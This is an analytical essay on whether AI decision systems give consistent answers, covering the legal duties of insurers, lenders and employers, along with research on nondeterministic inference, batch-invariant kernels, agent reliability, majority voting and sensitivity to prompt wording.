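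For many types of insurance, filing rules also require consistent prices. Insurers have to file their rates and rating rules with the state and then charge what those rules produce. The two neighbors have the same rating characteristics, so at least one of their quotes must depart from the filed rules.

Insurance claims are a harder case because state laws on claims handling often penalize an insurer only if it misbehaves often enough to show a general business practice, or knowingly disregards the law. An AI system that decides one claim inconsistently might therefore not violate these laws, but inconsistent decisions on thousands of claims could show a general practice. In many states only the insurance commissioner can enforce these laws, so a policyholder who suspects an inconsistent decision may have to persuade the commissioner to investigate.

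The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI, which many states have adopted, reminds insurers that these laws apply to decisions made with AI. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written program for governing its AI systems, including testing them for errors and bias. The duty to treat like risks alike comes from the older statutes rather than the bulletin.

### Credit and employment

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires an American lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be ones the lender actually considered, and it isn't enough to say that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

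This duty covers the explanation of a refusal, so a lender can comply with it while its system gives different decisions on the same application. For example, a letter that cites an applicant's short time in her job may give a true and relevant reason even if a second run would have approved her.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination could also create legal risk for a lender whose AI system makes unstable decisions. Fair-lending examiners have long compared the files of similar applicants from different groups, concentrating on marginal ones, where the lender had some choice. When the judge model Jev graded chemistry, the decisions that flipped on repeat runs were also marginal ones. If a lender's model behaves the same way, some very similar applicants will get opposite decisions, and in some of those pairs the rejected applicant will be Black and the accepted one white.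 The lender would then have to explain the difference. Chance might be the true explanation, but the lender would need a lot of test data to show that.

Discrimination law does not require a private American employer to hire consistently, or even sensibly, as long as it does not reject people for a forbidden reason. Inconsistent decisions matter mainly as evidence of discrimination. A rejected applicant can point to a comparator, someone from another group with similar qualifications who got the job, and argue that the employer's stated reason is false. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit required comparators to be similar "in all material respects", which is often hard to show with real people.

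In principle, discrimination is much easier to test for in a model than in a person, because a tester can change the name on an application and run it again. British courts already allow a hypothetical comparator, and a rerun would give them an actual result to compare. But a single pair of runs proves very little if the model is noisy. Suppose it ignores names and rejects half of all applications at random. If a tester runs the same application once as Grace Okafor and once as Anna Novak, there is a 25 percent chance that the model will reject Okafor and accept Novak. The tester needs many runs under each name to distinguish bias from noise.

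Some newer laws cover hiring software directly, but they don't require tests for noise either. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that tossed a coin for every applicant would do very well in this audit because it would select every group at about the same rate.

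Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as employment, lending and insurance, but it never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the new law, businesses must tell people when they use an automated system, and people who receive an adverse decision can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review. Neither version requires a business to show that its system would make the same decision twice.

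### Data protection

European data protection law gives people a way to challenge an automated decision, whether or not it was consistent. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organizations can make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. In the third, the authorizing law must provide suitable safeguards.

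Britain has loosened the restriction but kept similar safeguards. Since February 5, 2026, organizations there have generally been free to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits on those that involve sensitive data, such as health data. Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires organizations to inform the person affected about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article applies only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision, so the Home Office would presumably argue that it doesn't cover asylum decisions, which caseworkers make.

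Human review can correct an unlucky refusal, but it is a poor remedy for inconsistency in general, because people the system wrongly accepts have no reason to complain.

The duty to explain may do more for consistency than the right to human review. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It suggested that telling her the extent to which different data would have changed the result might be enough.

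Such an explanation makes sense only if the system has repeat consistency. A company might tell an applicant that another €200 of monthly income would have secured her the contract. If the system refuses her unchanged application on half of all runs, that statement is wrong, because she might have got the contract without the extra income. An accurate explanation would be that the extra income would have raised her chance from, say, 50 to 70 percent. Few companies would want to tell applicants this, so the duty to explain gives them a reason to make their decisions more stable, even though the GDPR never mentions stability.

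### Do financial rules require identical output?

Technical papers sometimes claim that financial regulation already requires AI output to be reproducible. For example, *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) says, "Regulators demand proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs." If this were true, most of the language models that banks use might be unlawful, since even setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical text.

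The regulators that the paper quotes ask for less than this. The paper attributes a call for "consistent and traceable decision-making" to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. It attributes "clear accountability across the AI lifecycle" to the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and "proper documentation of AI system outcomes" to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Only the first quotation mentions consistency, and it concerns decisions, not wording. The Financial Stability Board cannot bind banks directly, and the CFTC document is a staff advisory that reminds firms of their existing obligations.

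The paper also relies on SR 11-7 and the OCC's equivalent guidance, which it describes as requiring independent validation, monitoring and documentation of models. None of these requires identical output, and the agencies have since withdrawn both documents. The replacement guidance excludes generative AI and is not enforceable.

The experiment behind the claim is still useful. Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on three kinds of financial task, running each task 16 times per setting. The models answered questions about banks' annual filings, wrote client summaries and generated database queries. At temperature zero, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B, produced identical output every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B scored only 12.5 percent for consistency on each task. Sixteen identical runs are encouraging, but they are statistically compatible with a true consistency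 rate as low as 81 percent.

They then classified the large model as "non-compliant" and recommended small ones for regulated work, including credit decisions. That goes well beyond the evidence, since they tested no credit decisions and their main measure counted any difference in the text as a failure. They acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness. Both authors work for IBM, which makes Granite. Their separate check on figures allowed differences of up to 5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a legal demand for identical output.

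The belief probably comes from confusing two things an auditor might want, reconstructing a past decision and reproducing it. Reconstructing a decision means seeing what information the lender had, what the system produced and what reasons the applicant received. Financial rules often require records of this kind. Regulation B, for example, generally makes lenders keep consumer applications and the information used to evaluate them for 25 months. Reproducing a decision means running the system again and getting the same answer. With a traditional scorecard, a lender that could reconstruct a decision could usually reproduce it too, so regulators had little reason to distinguish them. With a language model, a bank can have a complete record of a refusal and still get an approval when it reruns the file.

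### The rules compared

| Rule | What must be stable | Who must show it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Performance: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider of the system | December 2, 2027 (stand-alone systems); August 2, 2028 (systems in products) |
| SR 26-2, US banks | Nothing enforceable; governance guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI | Nobody | April 17, 2026 |
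| OCC examiner framework | Nothing enforceable; governance that allows for variable output | Nobody, though examiners may ask | November 4, 2026 |
| OSFI Guideline E-23, Canada | Governance of models, including AI | Bank or insurer | May 1, 2027 |
| US state insurance laws | Decisions: mainly prices, and sometimes benefits and terms, for like risks | Insurer, to the state regulator | In force |
| US credit law | No general stability; specific reasons for refusal and no discrimination on protected grounds | Lender | In force |
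| US employment discrimination law | No general stability; no different treatment on protected grounds | Rejected applicant, after the employer gives its reason | In force |
| Colorado's replacement AI law | Governance: notice, explanation and human review | Business using the system | January 1, 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nothing directly; a right to contest most fully automated decisions | Organization making the decision | In force since May 2018 |
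| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Nothing directly; a right to contest fully automated decisions | Organization making the decision | In force since February 5, 2026 |

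## Why can the same input produce different decisions?

A language model can reach different decisions on the same file for two basic reasons. The program usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's scores, and those scores can shift slightly with the server's load. Either can change a token, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from different text. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice but not the shifts in the scores.

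### Temperature zero and rounding

Computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model computes each token's score from a huge number of sums, so small differences like this can change the scores.

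The order of addition changes because providers process many customers' requests together in batches of varying size. When a batch is small, the software may split each sum into more pieces so that no core on the graphics chip sits idle. Anna Novak's file could therefore get slightly different scores on a quiet night and a busy morning, although no information from the other customers' requests enters hers. A common alternative explanation is that the order changes because the cores finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines argued against this in September 2025, because the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gives exactly the same result every time.

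The differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose "accept" has a score of 2.001 and "refuse" has 2.000, and a change in rounding lowers the score of "accept" by 0.002. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "accept" would fall by only a twentieth of a percentage point. But at a temperature of 0, the program always picks the token with the higher score, so it would switch from always accepting Novak to always refusing her.

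In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on a server running SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed.

Load can also make a model look more stable than it is, if a tester runs all the repeats under similar conditions. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), nine of ten runs of one case at temperature zero agreed. Six days later, three more runs all gave the opposite answer to those nine. An unannounced change by the vendor could also explain the reversal. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. The data could not show whether the model had changed or was more variable than the first three runs suggested.

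### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines also wrote and published a fix, a set of batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. These kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, the prompt about Richard Feynman, which had produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs, produced the same text every time.

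The fixed order wastes some of the chip's capacity. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the company improved one kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced the same fix for SGLang later that month.

At first, making one customer's answers reproducible also slowed the server for other customers. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of the eleven requests a server was handling needed a reproducible answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56 percent. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74 percent. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why engineers mostly used deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

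By November 2026 the slowdown was much smaller. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the software picks a different kernel for each batch. They fixed that choice in advance and served two open models at 1.04 to 1.17 times the ordinary time per token. The deterministic modes built into the usual serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times the ordinary time. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason for an agency that runs an open model on its own machines to accept varying outputs. An agency that rents a closed model depends on the vendor to install such a system.

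### From one token to a different verdict

A changed token is often harmless, as when a model writes "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York", but it is more dangerous at the start of a long argument. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning, and that reasoning models are especially prone to this.

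*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 hard legal questions, each drawn from a US federal appeals case in which one judge had dissented. A model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. The three models were then asked which party should win, 20 times per question at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 picked each party at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent.

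These figures are shares of questions, and they depend on the number of runs. If a model favors one party 95 percent of the time, there is a 64 percent chance that 20 runs will include at least one answer for the other party. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a disproportionate number of questions with only a few dissenting answers, so two runs would have disagreed much less often than these figures suggest.

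A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. In a free-speech case, for example, the result depended on whether a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models sometimes answered that it was and sometimes that it wasn't.

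The evidence suggests that models flip less often when they reason more. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, an early reasoning model with its temperature fixed at 1, on 50 of the questions. It gave both answers on 28 percent of them, which suggests that it was more stable than GPT-4o despite the random draws. A longer chain of reasoning has more places to diverge, but it may also give the model more chances to reach the same conclusion in different ways.

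### Do current models still flip?

Newer models still give different answers to identical requests. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven commercial models in October 2026, each through two routes, such as the vendor's own service and a cloud platform. The models read public documents about blood glucose meters and labeled a requirement "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent the same 70 requests to each of the fourteen deployments five times a day on two consecutive days. Twelve deployments changed at least one label, ten of them within a single day. The table gives the first day's results for some of the deployments.

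| Model and route | Requests (of 70) whose label changed within five runs | Chance that two runs give different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 13.7% |

A model with a zero in the table may still be unstable. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each request the same label all five times within a day, but one request's label changed from the first day to the second. Most of these models also ran with ordinary sampling, because eight of the fourteen deployments rejected a temperature of zero and the four Google ones ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero without reasoning, and it still changed four labels through one of its routes.

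For one request, Claude Opus 5.5 had to judge on five runs whether a study had included at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. On one run, it looked at a study that used ten meters and answered "Satisfied". On another, it looked at a different study in the same document, with only two measurements per meter, and answered "Not satisfied". On the other three, it answered "Cannot determine". The runs diverged when the model chose its evidence, before it had any numbers to compare. An agency's model could similarly quote Novak's discharge letter on one run and her phone records on the next.

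Suzuki also turned reasoning down on the eight deployments that allowed it, and more labels changed on seven of them. On GPT-6 Luna, accessed through OpenAI's own service, the number of changed labels rose from 14 requests to 42.

The clearest evidence about the cause comes from Suzuki, who ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model, on one machine. With eight programs sending requests at once, the model changed its label on 5 of the 70 requests when it used ordinary kernels. With batch-invariant kernels, every character of its output stayed the same, and the run took 18 percent longer. Suzuki works for the company that built this deterministic system, and no outsider has reproduced the result yet, but it agrees with what Thinking Machines found a year earlier.

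Models that write no reasoning can be very stable. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 questions twice to five decision models of the same kind as Jev, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. Four models chose the same answer both times for every question, and the fifth did so for 96 percent of the questions. Even with 50 matching pairs, the true rate of changed answers could still be almost 6 percent. The probabilities also changed slightly between runs, so the answer to a question close enough to the threshold could change.

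### Identical text and identical decisions

Claude Opus 5.5 changed its text on all 70 of Suzuki's requests but changed its label on only 11. Khatchadourian and Franco's test on financial tasks compared texts, so by that measure the model would have been inconsistent on all 70.

Their experiment shows that the type of task matters. When they raised the temperature from zero to 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote the same database query all 16 times, but its answers about annual filings matched only 56 percent of the time. A query has a strict format, which leaves the model fewer ways to vary its output.

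Khatchadourian and Franco also attributed the inconsistency of GPT-OSS-120B to its size and architecture. Size is an unlikely cause, because in Thinking Machines' experiment a Qwen model about twice as large produced 1,000 identical texts once the kernels were fixed. Serving software may well explain much of the difference that Khatchadourian and Franco saw between models.

Larger models can look more consistent than small ones when researchers compare answers instead of texts. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked open models multiple-choice questions ten times each and counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers matched. At a temperature of 0.3, small models were consistent on 53 to 79 percent of general-knowledge questions, and models roughly ten times larger on 96 to 99 percent. These were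 older models answering exam questions, and the temperature was above zero, so the result doesn't directly contradict Khatchadourian and Franco's. But a bank that needs consistent decisions should not choose a small model just because its text is stable.

### Agents

An agent has more opportunities to diverge because it also chooses which tools to use, and each result becomes part of the input for its next step. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that 60 percent of the divergence between repeated runs began in the first two steps, and that ambiguous instructions affected consistency more than the choice of model did.

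Even a capable agent can fail a task it has solved before. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, report that an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78 percent of computer tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 percent in all ten. They then ran three smaller agents at temperature zero with batch-invariant kernels. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for two of the agents, from 12.5 to 18.0 percent and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for the third. Deterministic software makes the model respond the same way to the same input, but a web page that loads a second later than before gives the agent a different input.

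Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied whether agents have become more consistent as models have improved. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

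They define outcome consistency as

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t-1\right)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs on task $t$ that succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, $\hat{p}_t$ is 0.8 and the task scores $(1.6-1)^2=0.36$. Three successes score only 0.04. Five failures score 1, the same as five successes, because the agent did equally badly every time.

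The formula has some quirks that matter to anyone who wants to use it in a rule. An agent that succeeds half the time, at random, would score 0.2 on average over five runs, not zero. The formula also compares only whether the runs succeeded or failed, not the decisions themselves, so an agent that offered Novak five different wrong amounts of benefit would get a perfect score.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

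Rabanser and colleagues also calculated an overall reliability score. It averages consistency (including in the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses), robustness to rewording and technical faults, and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much faster.

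Part of that gap may come from the consistency measure itself. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in four runs out of five is far more useful, but its consistency score has dropped from 1 to 0.36. The effect reverses as agents approach perfection. If 90 percent of all runs succeed, outcome consistency cannot be lower than 0.64, and at 100 percent it must be 1. The finding therefore describes agents that are good but not yet excellent. The study also used only one agent design for each benchmark and included no legal decisions. Vendors have released stronger models since then.

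### Majority voting

An agency can reduce flips without touching the kernels by running each file several times and taking the most common decision. Suppose the model accepts Novak with probability 0.7 on any run, independently of the others. Two single runs agree if both accept or both refuse, which happens with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. The probability that at least three runs out of five accept is

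$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k}\approx 0.837$$

so two five-run majorities agree with probability $0.837^2+0.163^2$, or about 73 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Chance of "accept" on one run | Two single runs agree | Two five-run majorities agree | Two eleven-run majorities agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 50.5% | 52% | 54% |
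| 70% | 58% | 73% | 86% |
| 90% | 82% | 98% | Over 99% |

Majority voting works best on files where the model's decisions are already fairly stable. If the model splits evenly between two decisions, voting doesn't improve consistency, however many runs the agency pays for. If it reaches one decision in 55 percent of runs, two separate votes of 101 runs each would agree only about 74 percent of the time.

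In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of deliberately similar answers 50 times each. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict 95 percent of the time, and 15 runs for the least stable questions.

Those calculations assume that the runs are independent, but runs made within the same hour may share the same server load and software. In the case from *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a majority vote on the first day would almost certainly have produced one decision, and a vote six days later the other. An agency that uses majority votes should therefore spread its test runs over several days.

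It also needs a rule for ties, which can occur even with an odd number of runs if there are more than two possible decisions. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) ran each scenario three times and settled ties in favor of the verdict "equal". This convention is harmless in research, but a benefits office that settles ties in favor of "refuse" has made a policy decision to turn applicants down when the result is uncertain.

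### Close cases

Fixing the output, either with batch-invariant kernels or by saving the first answer and reusing it, lets an auditor reproduce a refusal and lets an engineer who changes one setting list exactly which decisions changed. But if the model was almost evenly split on Novak's case, it still is, even though the agency now sees the same answer every time.

The split can reappear when something irrelevant changes. Suzuki moved the deterministic system to a different model of graphics chip, and 30 of 650 labels changed on identical prompts. Each system reproduced its own answers perfectly. If two regional offices had different chips, Novak's result could depend on where she lived, and rerunning her file in either office would not reveal it. Grace Okafor's file might also get a different result from Novak's in the same office, because her name produces different tokens and therefore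 slightly different scores.

Disagreement between repeated runs is useful because it shows which files are close calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reran judge models ten times at temperature zero. About 5 percent of the main judge's verdicts flipped overall, but about 40 percent flipped on the items where its verdict changed at least once. An agency could send such files to a person. A deterministic system gives the same result on every identical run, so the agency would have to introduce variation, for example by running the file on a second type of chip or by rewording it (described in the next section).

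A clearer rule can settle many close cases without a person having to decide each one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions for their computer tasks to spell out what counted as success. The share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three attempts rose from 45 to 58 percent. The new instructions drew on the benchmark's scoring code, so they gave the agents unusually good guidance. But a benefits agency knows how it wants its rules applied and can write that down. If its guidance said that any hospital stay covering the deadline was good cause, Novak's case would no longer be close.

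## How much does wording change the decision?

Small edits to a case file rarely change a language model's decision. Retelling the same facts from another point of view, or adding "not" to the question, changes it much more often, at least in the older models that most studies tested. Making the software deterministic does not prevent this, because a reworded file is a different input.

### Facts, questions and layout

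People can word the facts or the question differently, or change the layout of a prompt, without meaning to change the case. Claimants and caseworkers supply the facts. Anna Novak might write "I was in hospital until day 33", and a caseworker might record this as "Claimant states that she was in hospital until day 33". The agency's developers write the question, such as "Was there good cause?" or "Was there no good cause?", and choose the layout, including whether headings are in capitals.

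The wording of the facts varies from claimant to claimant, so a model that is sensitive to it treats people unequally. The question and the layout are usually the same for everyone, so a model that is sensitive to those still treats claimants alike. But a developer's choice of phrasing may then make the agency stricter without anyone having decided that it should be.

The model computes its scores from every token in the prompt, so any of these changes can change the scores. "Claimant states" may lower the score of "accept", because writers often use such phrases when they doubt what follows. A negative question reverses the meaning of "yes", so a model with a slight tendency to answer yes will lean toward accepting Novak when asked "Was there good cause?" and toward refusing her when asked "Was there no good cause?" The order of the options can also matter if the model tends to pick the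 first. Capitals and separators carry no information about the case, but they change the tokens, and nothing in the model's design makes their effect exactly zero.

A simplified formula shows why some cases flip and others don't. If $d$ is the lead that the facts give "accept" over "refuse", and $w$ is the push that the wording adds, then at a temperature of 1

$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+w)}}$$

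In the earlier example with two tokens, "accept" had a lead of 0.4. If the model's habit of answering yes adds 1 point to the score for yes, Novak's chance of acceptance is 80 percent under the positive question and 35 percent under the negative one. With a lead of 3, the same habit lowers the chance only from 98 to 88 percent. At temperature zero, switching from the positive to the negative question always reverses the decision when the lead is 0.4, but never when it is 3.

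### Layout

The best-known evidence on layout comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the words of each prompt and changed only its formatting, such as capitals in the labels, separators, spacing and the numbering of options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification tasks, and the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, changing the format moved a Llama model's accuracy by 76 points.

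A format that worked well with one model often did badly with another, so an agency that had found a good format for its old model would have had to search again when it changed models. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 or earlier and the way the researchers read their answers may have exaggerated the effect.

### Questions with "not" in them

American judges have already asked chatbots what words mean. US courts often ask how an ordinary English speaker would understand a contract. In an insurance case involving the word "landscaping" and an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what the word ordinarily means and wrote that they could be useful for such questions.

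Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether a model's answer depends on how the question is asked. They gave 15 models 138 hypothetical insurance disputes and asked in nine different forms whether the policy covered the loss. In one dispute, a policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages the driver's GPS. A model's majority verdict on a dispute is the one it gave under most of the forms. The table shows which forms produced the minority verdicts.

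| Form of the question | Share of all minority verdicts |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 3% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 5% |
| Is John not covered? | 8% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 8% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 17% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 21% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 15% |
| Options: A. covered, B. not covered | 14% |
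| Options: A. not covered, B. covered | 8% |

Across the nine forms of the question, models gave each verdict at least once in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Llama-70B's rate of "covered" verdicts shifted by 44 percentage points when the question changed from whether it agreed that John was covered to whether it agreed that he was not. The shift was 46 points for the version with extra training to follow instructions.

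The nine forms are logically equivalent because "covered" and "not covered" are the only possible verdicts. But Purushothama and colleagues concede that people also struggle with "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" Even a "yes" to "Is John not covered?" can be ambiguous in ordinary English, so no sensible agency would write its questions this way.

The count of 2,061 also doesn't distinguish between one dissenting form and four. A model that always answered yes and always picked option A would split five to four on every dispute, regardless of its content. The smallest instruction-trained Llama split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine forms in 125 disputes, so it was far more consistent than the headline figure suggests.

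Even without the four forms that produced the most minority verdicts, the models' verdicts were unanimous only 33 percent of the time. I would not apply that figure to current systems, because the researchers chose models with little or no training beyond predicting text and read the verdict from the probabilities of the first token, so no model could reason before answering.

In 2025, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi took the opposite approach, generating 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the results were also considerably sensitive to wording, across different models, training methods and ways of processing the answers. Five questions are too few to show how common the problem is, but with 2,000 versions of each, it is unlikely that one badly written paraphrase caused the sensitivity.

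Because of this sensitivity, someone can also reword a question until the model gives the answer they want, which the insurance study calls "prompt shopping". A judge or official could do this without bad intent, by rewording the question when the first answer looks wrong.

### Retelling the facts

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested whether rewording the facts changes a model's verdict. It used 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models, released in 2024 and 2025, then decided whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. The study compared each verdict with the most common one from three runs on the original post. A separate test changed the instructions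 on a smaller set of posts.

| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different location or an irrelevant extra sentence | 7.5% |
| One added sentence meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Same instructions, moved to a separate part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation first, then verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions or fixed verdicts, only the post | 55.0% |

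The paper treats the small edits as no worse than chance, because the models also gave differing verdicts across three identical runs on 8.3 percent of posts. That figure is not quite comparable to the flip rate for small edits. When three runs disagree, usually only one differs from the other two, so a fourth run would differ from the majority less than 8.3 percent of the time. If only two verdicts are plausible for each post, the comparable rate is about 3 to 6 percent. Small edits therefore probably cause a few flips.

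Point of view had a much larger effect. Retelling a post in the third person flipped 27.3 percent of verdicts, and a neutral first-person version flipped 21.3 percent. An agency makes a similar change whenever a caseworker summarizes a claimant's letter. But the retellings also dropped the forum's language, and the first-person version ended with "Am I at fault?" People can be a little at fault without being assholes, so some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable answers to a slightly different question.

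The sentences meant to shift blame are harder to interpret. Some say that the other person has done this before, which is new evidence that could justify a different verdict. Others only have the narrator deny fault. In one post, a man had questioned whether his girlfriend should drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" led three of the four models to switch from blaming no one to blaming him.

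The 55 percent in the last row is probably too high. Without fixed verdicts, the models gave general advice, and another model had to sort it into categories. Two people who did the same sorting agreed on only about two-thirds of the answers, so some apparent flips may be sorting errors. The 22.5 percent is more worrying because the instructions were identical and only their position changed.

Posts whose verdicts varied when repeated unchanged were also more likely to flip after rewording. The researchers ran posts 15 times, using 14 runs to measure how much the verdict varied and the remaining run as the baseline for counting flips, so that one unusual verdict could not affect both measurements. The predicted chance of a flip was 15 to 25 percent where the runs almost always agreed and 35 to 55 percent where they varied a lot. The correlation was positive for all four models, but its strength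 is uncertain because the paper reports 0.23 to 0.49 in one place and 0.37 to 0.71 in another.

Rerunning files is therefore a useful but imperfect way to find the close ones, since even the steadiest posts flipped fairly often.

### Evidence that models are robust

Newer models have done better on simple paraphrases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tested five models released by April 2026 on ten pairs of reworded dilemmas, with and without reasoning. Each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs in each mode, and the verdicts differed in six of the 100 comparisons overall. Only Qwen3.5 gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs in both modes.

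Ten pairs are too few to establish a low flip rate for any one model. A model that flips on one pair in five would still have a 38 percent chance of scoring at least nine out of ten. The study's author wrote the pairs, and no outside panel checked them.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, a study of whether models protect people and animals that are in little danger before they save property. In one scenario, rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolor, and the model has to choose which to move first. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 such questions. Two other models rejected any rewrite that changed the meaning or barely changed the wording, which left 262. Four models then answered each version four times.

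The rewrites made no statistically reliable difference to how often any of the four chose the person or animal. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell from 14.7 to 11.7 percent, Kimi K3's fell from 16.7 to 15.7 percent, and GLM 5.3 Flash's rose from 17.4 to 19.5 percent. Jev's rate fell from 78.6 to 73.0 percent, but the true change could have been anything from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10.

These are average rates, so they could hide individual decisions that flipped. The check is good evidence that these rewrites did not make the models systematically more protective, but it cannot show whether Novak's result would have been the same.

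*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports comparable stability in open-ended answers from 42 models. Rewording the prompts lowered the similarity between answers by only 0.04. But the measure compared the meaning of whole texts, and a letter that accepts Novak's excuse may score as very similar to one that refuses it.

### Is the sensitivity a scoring error?

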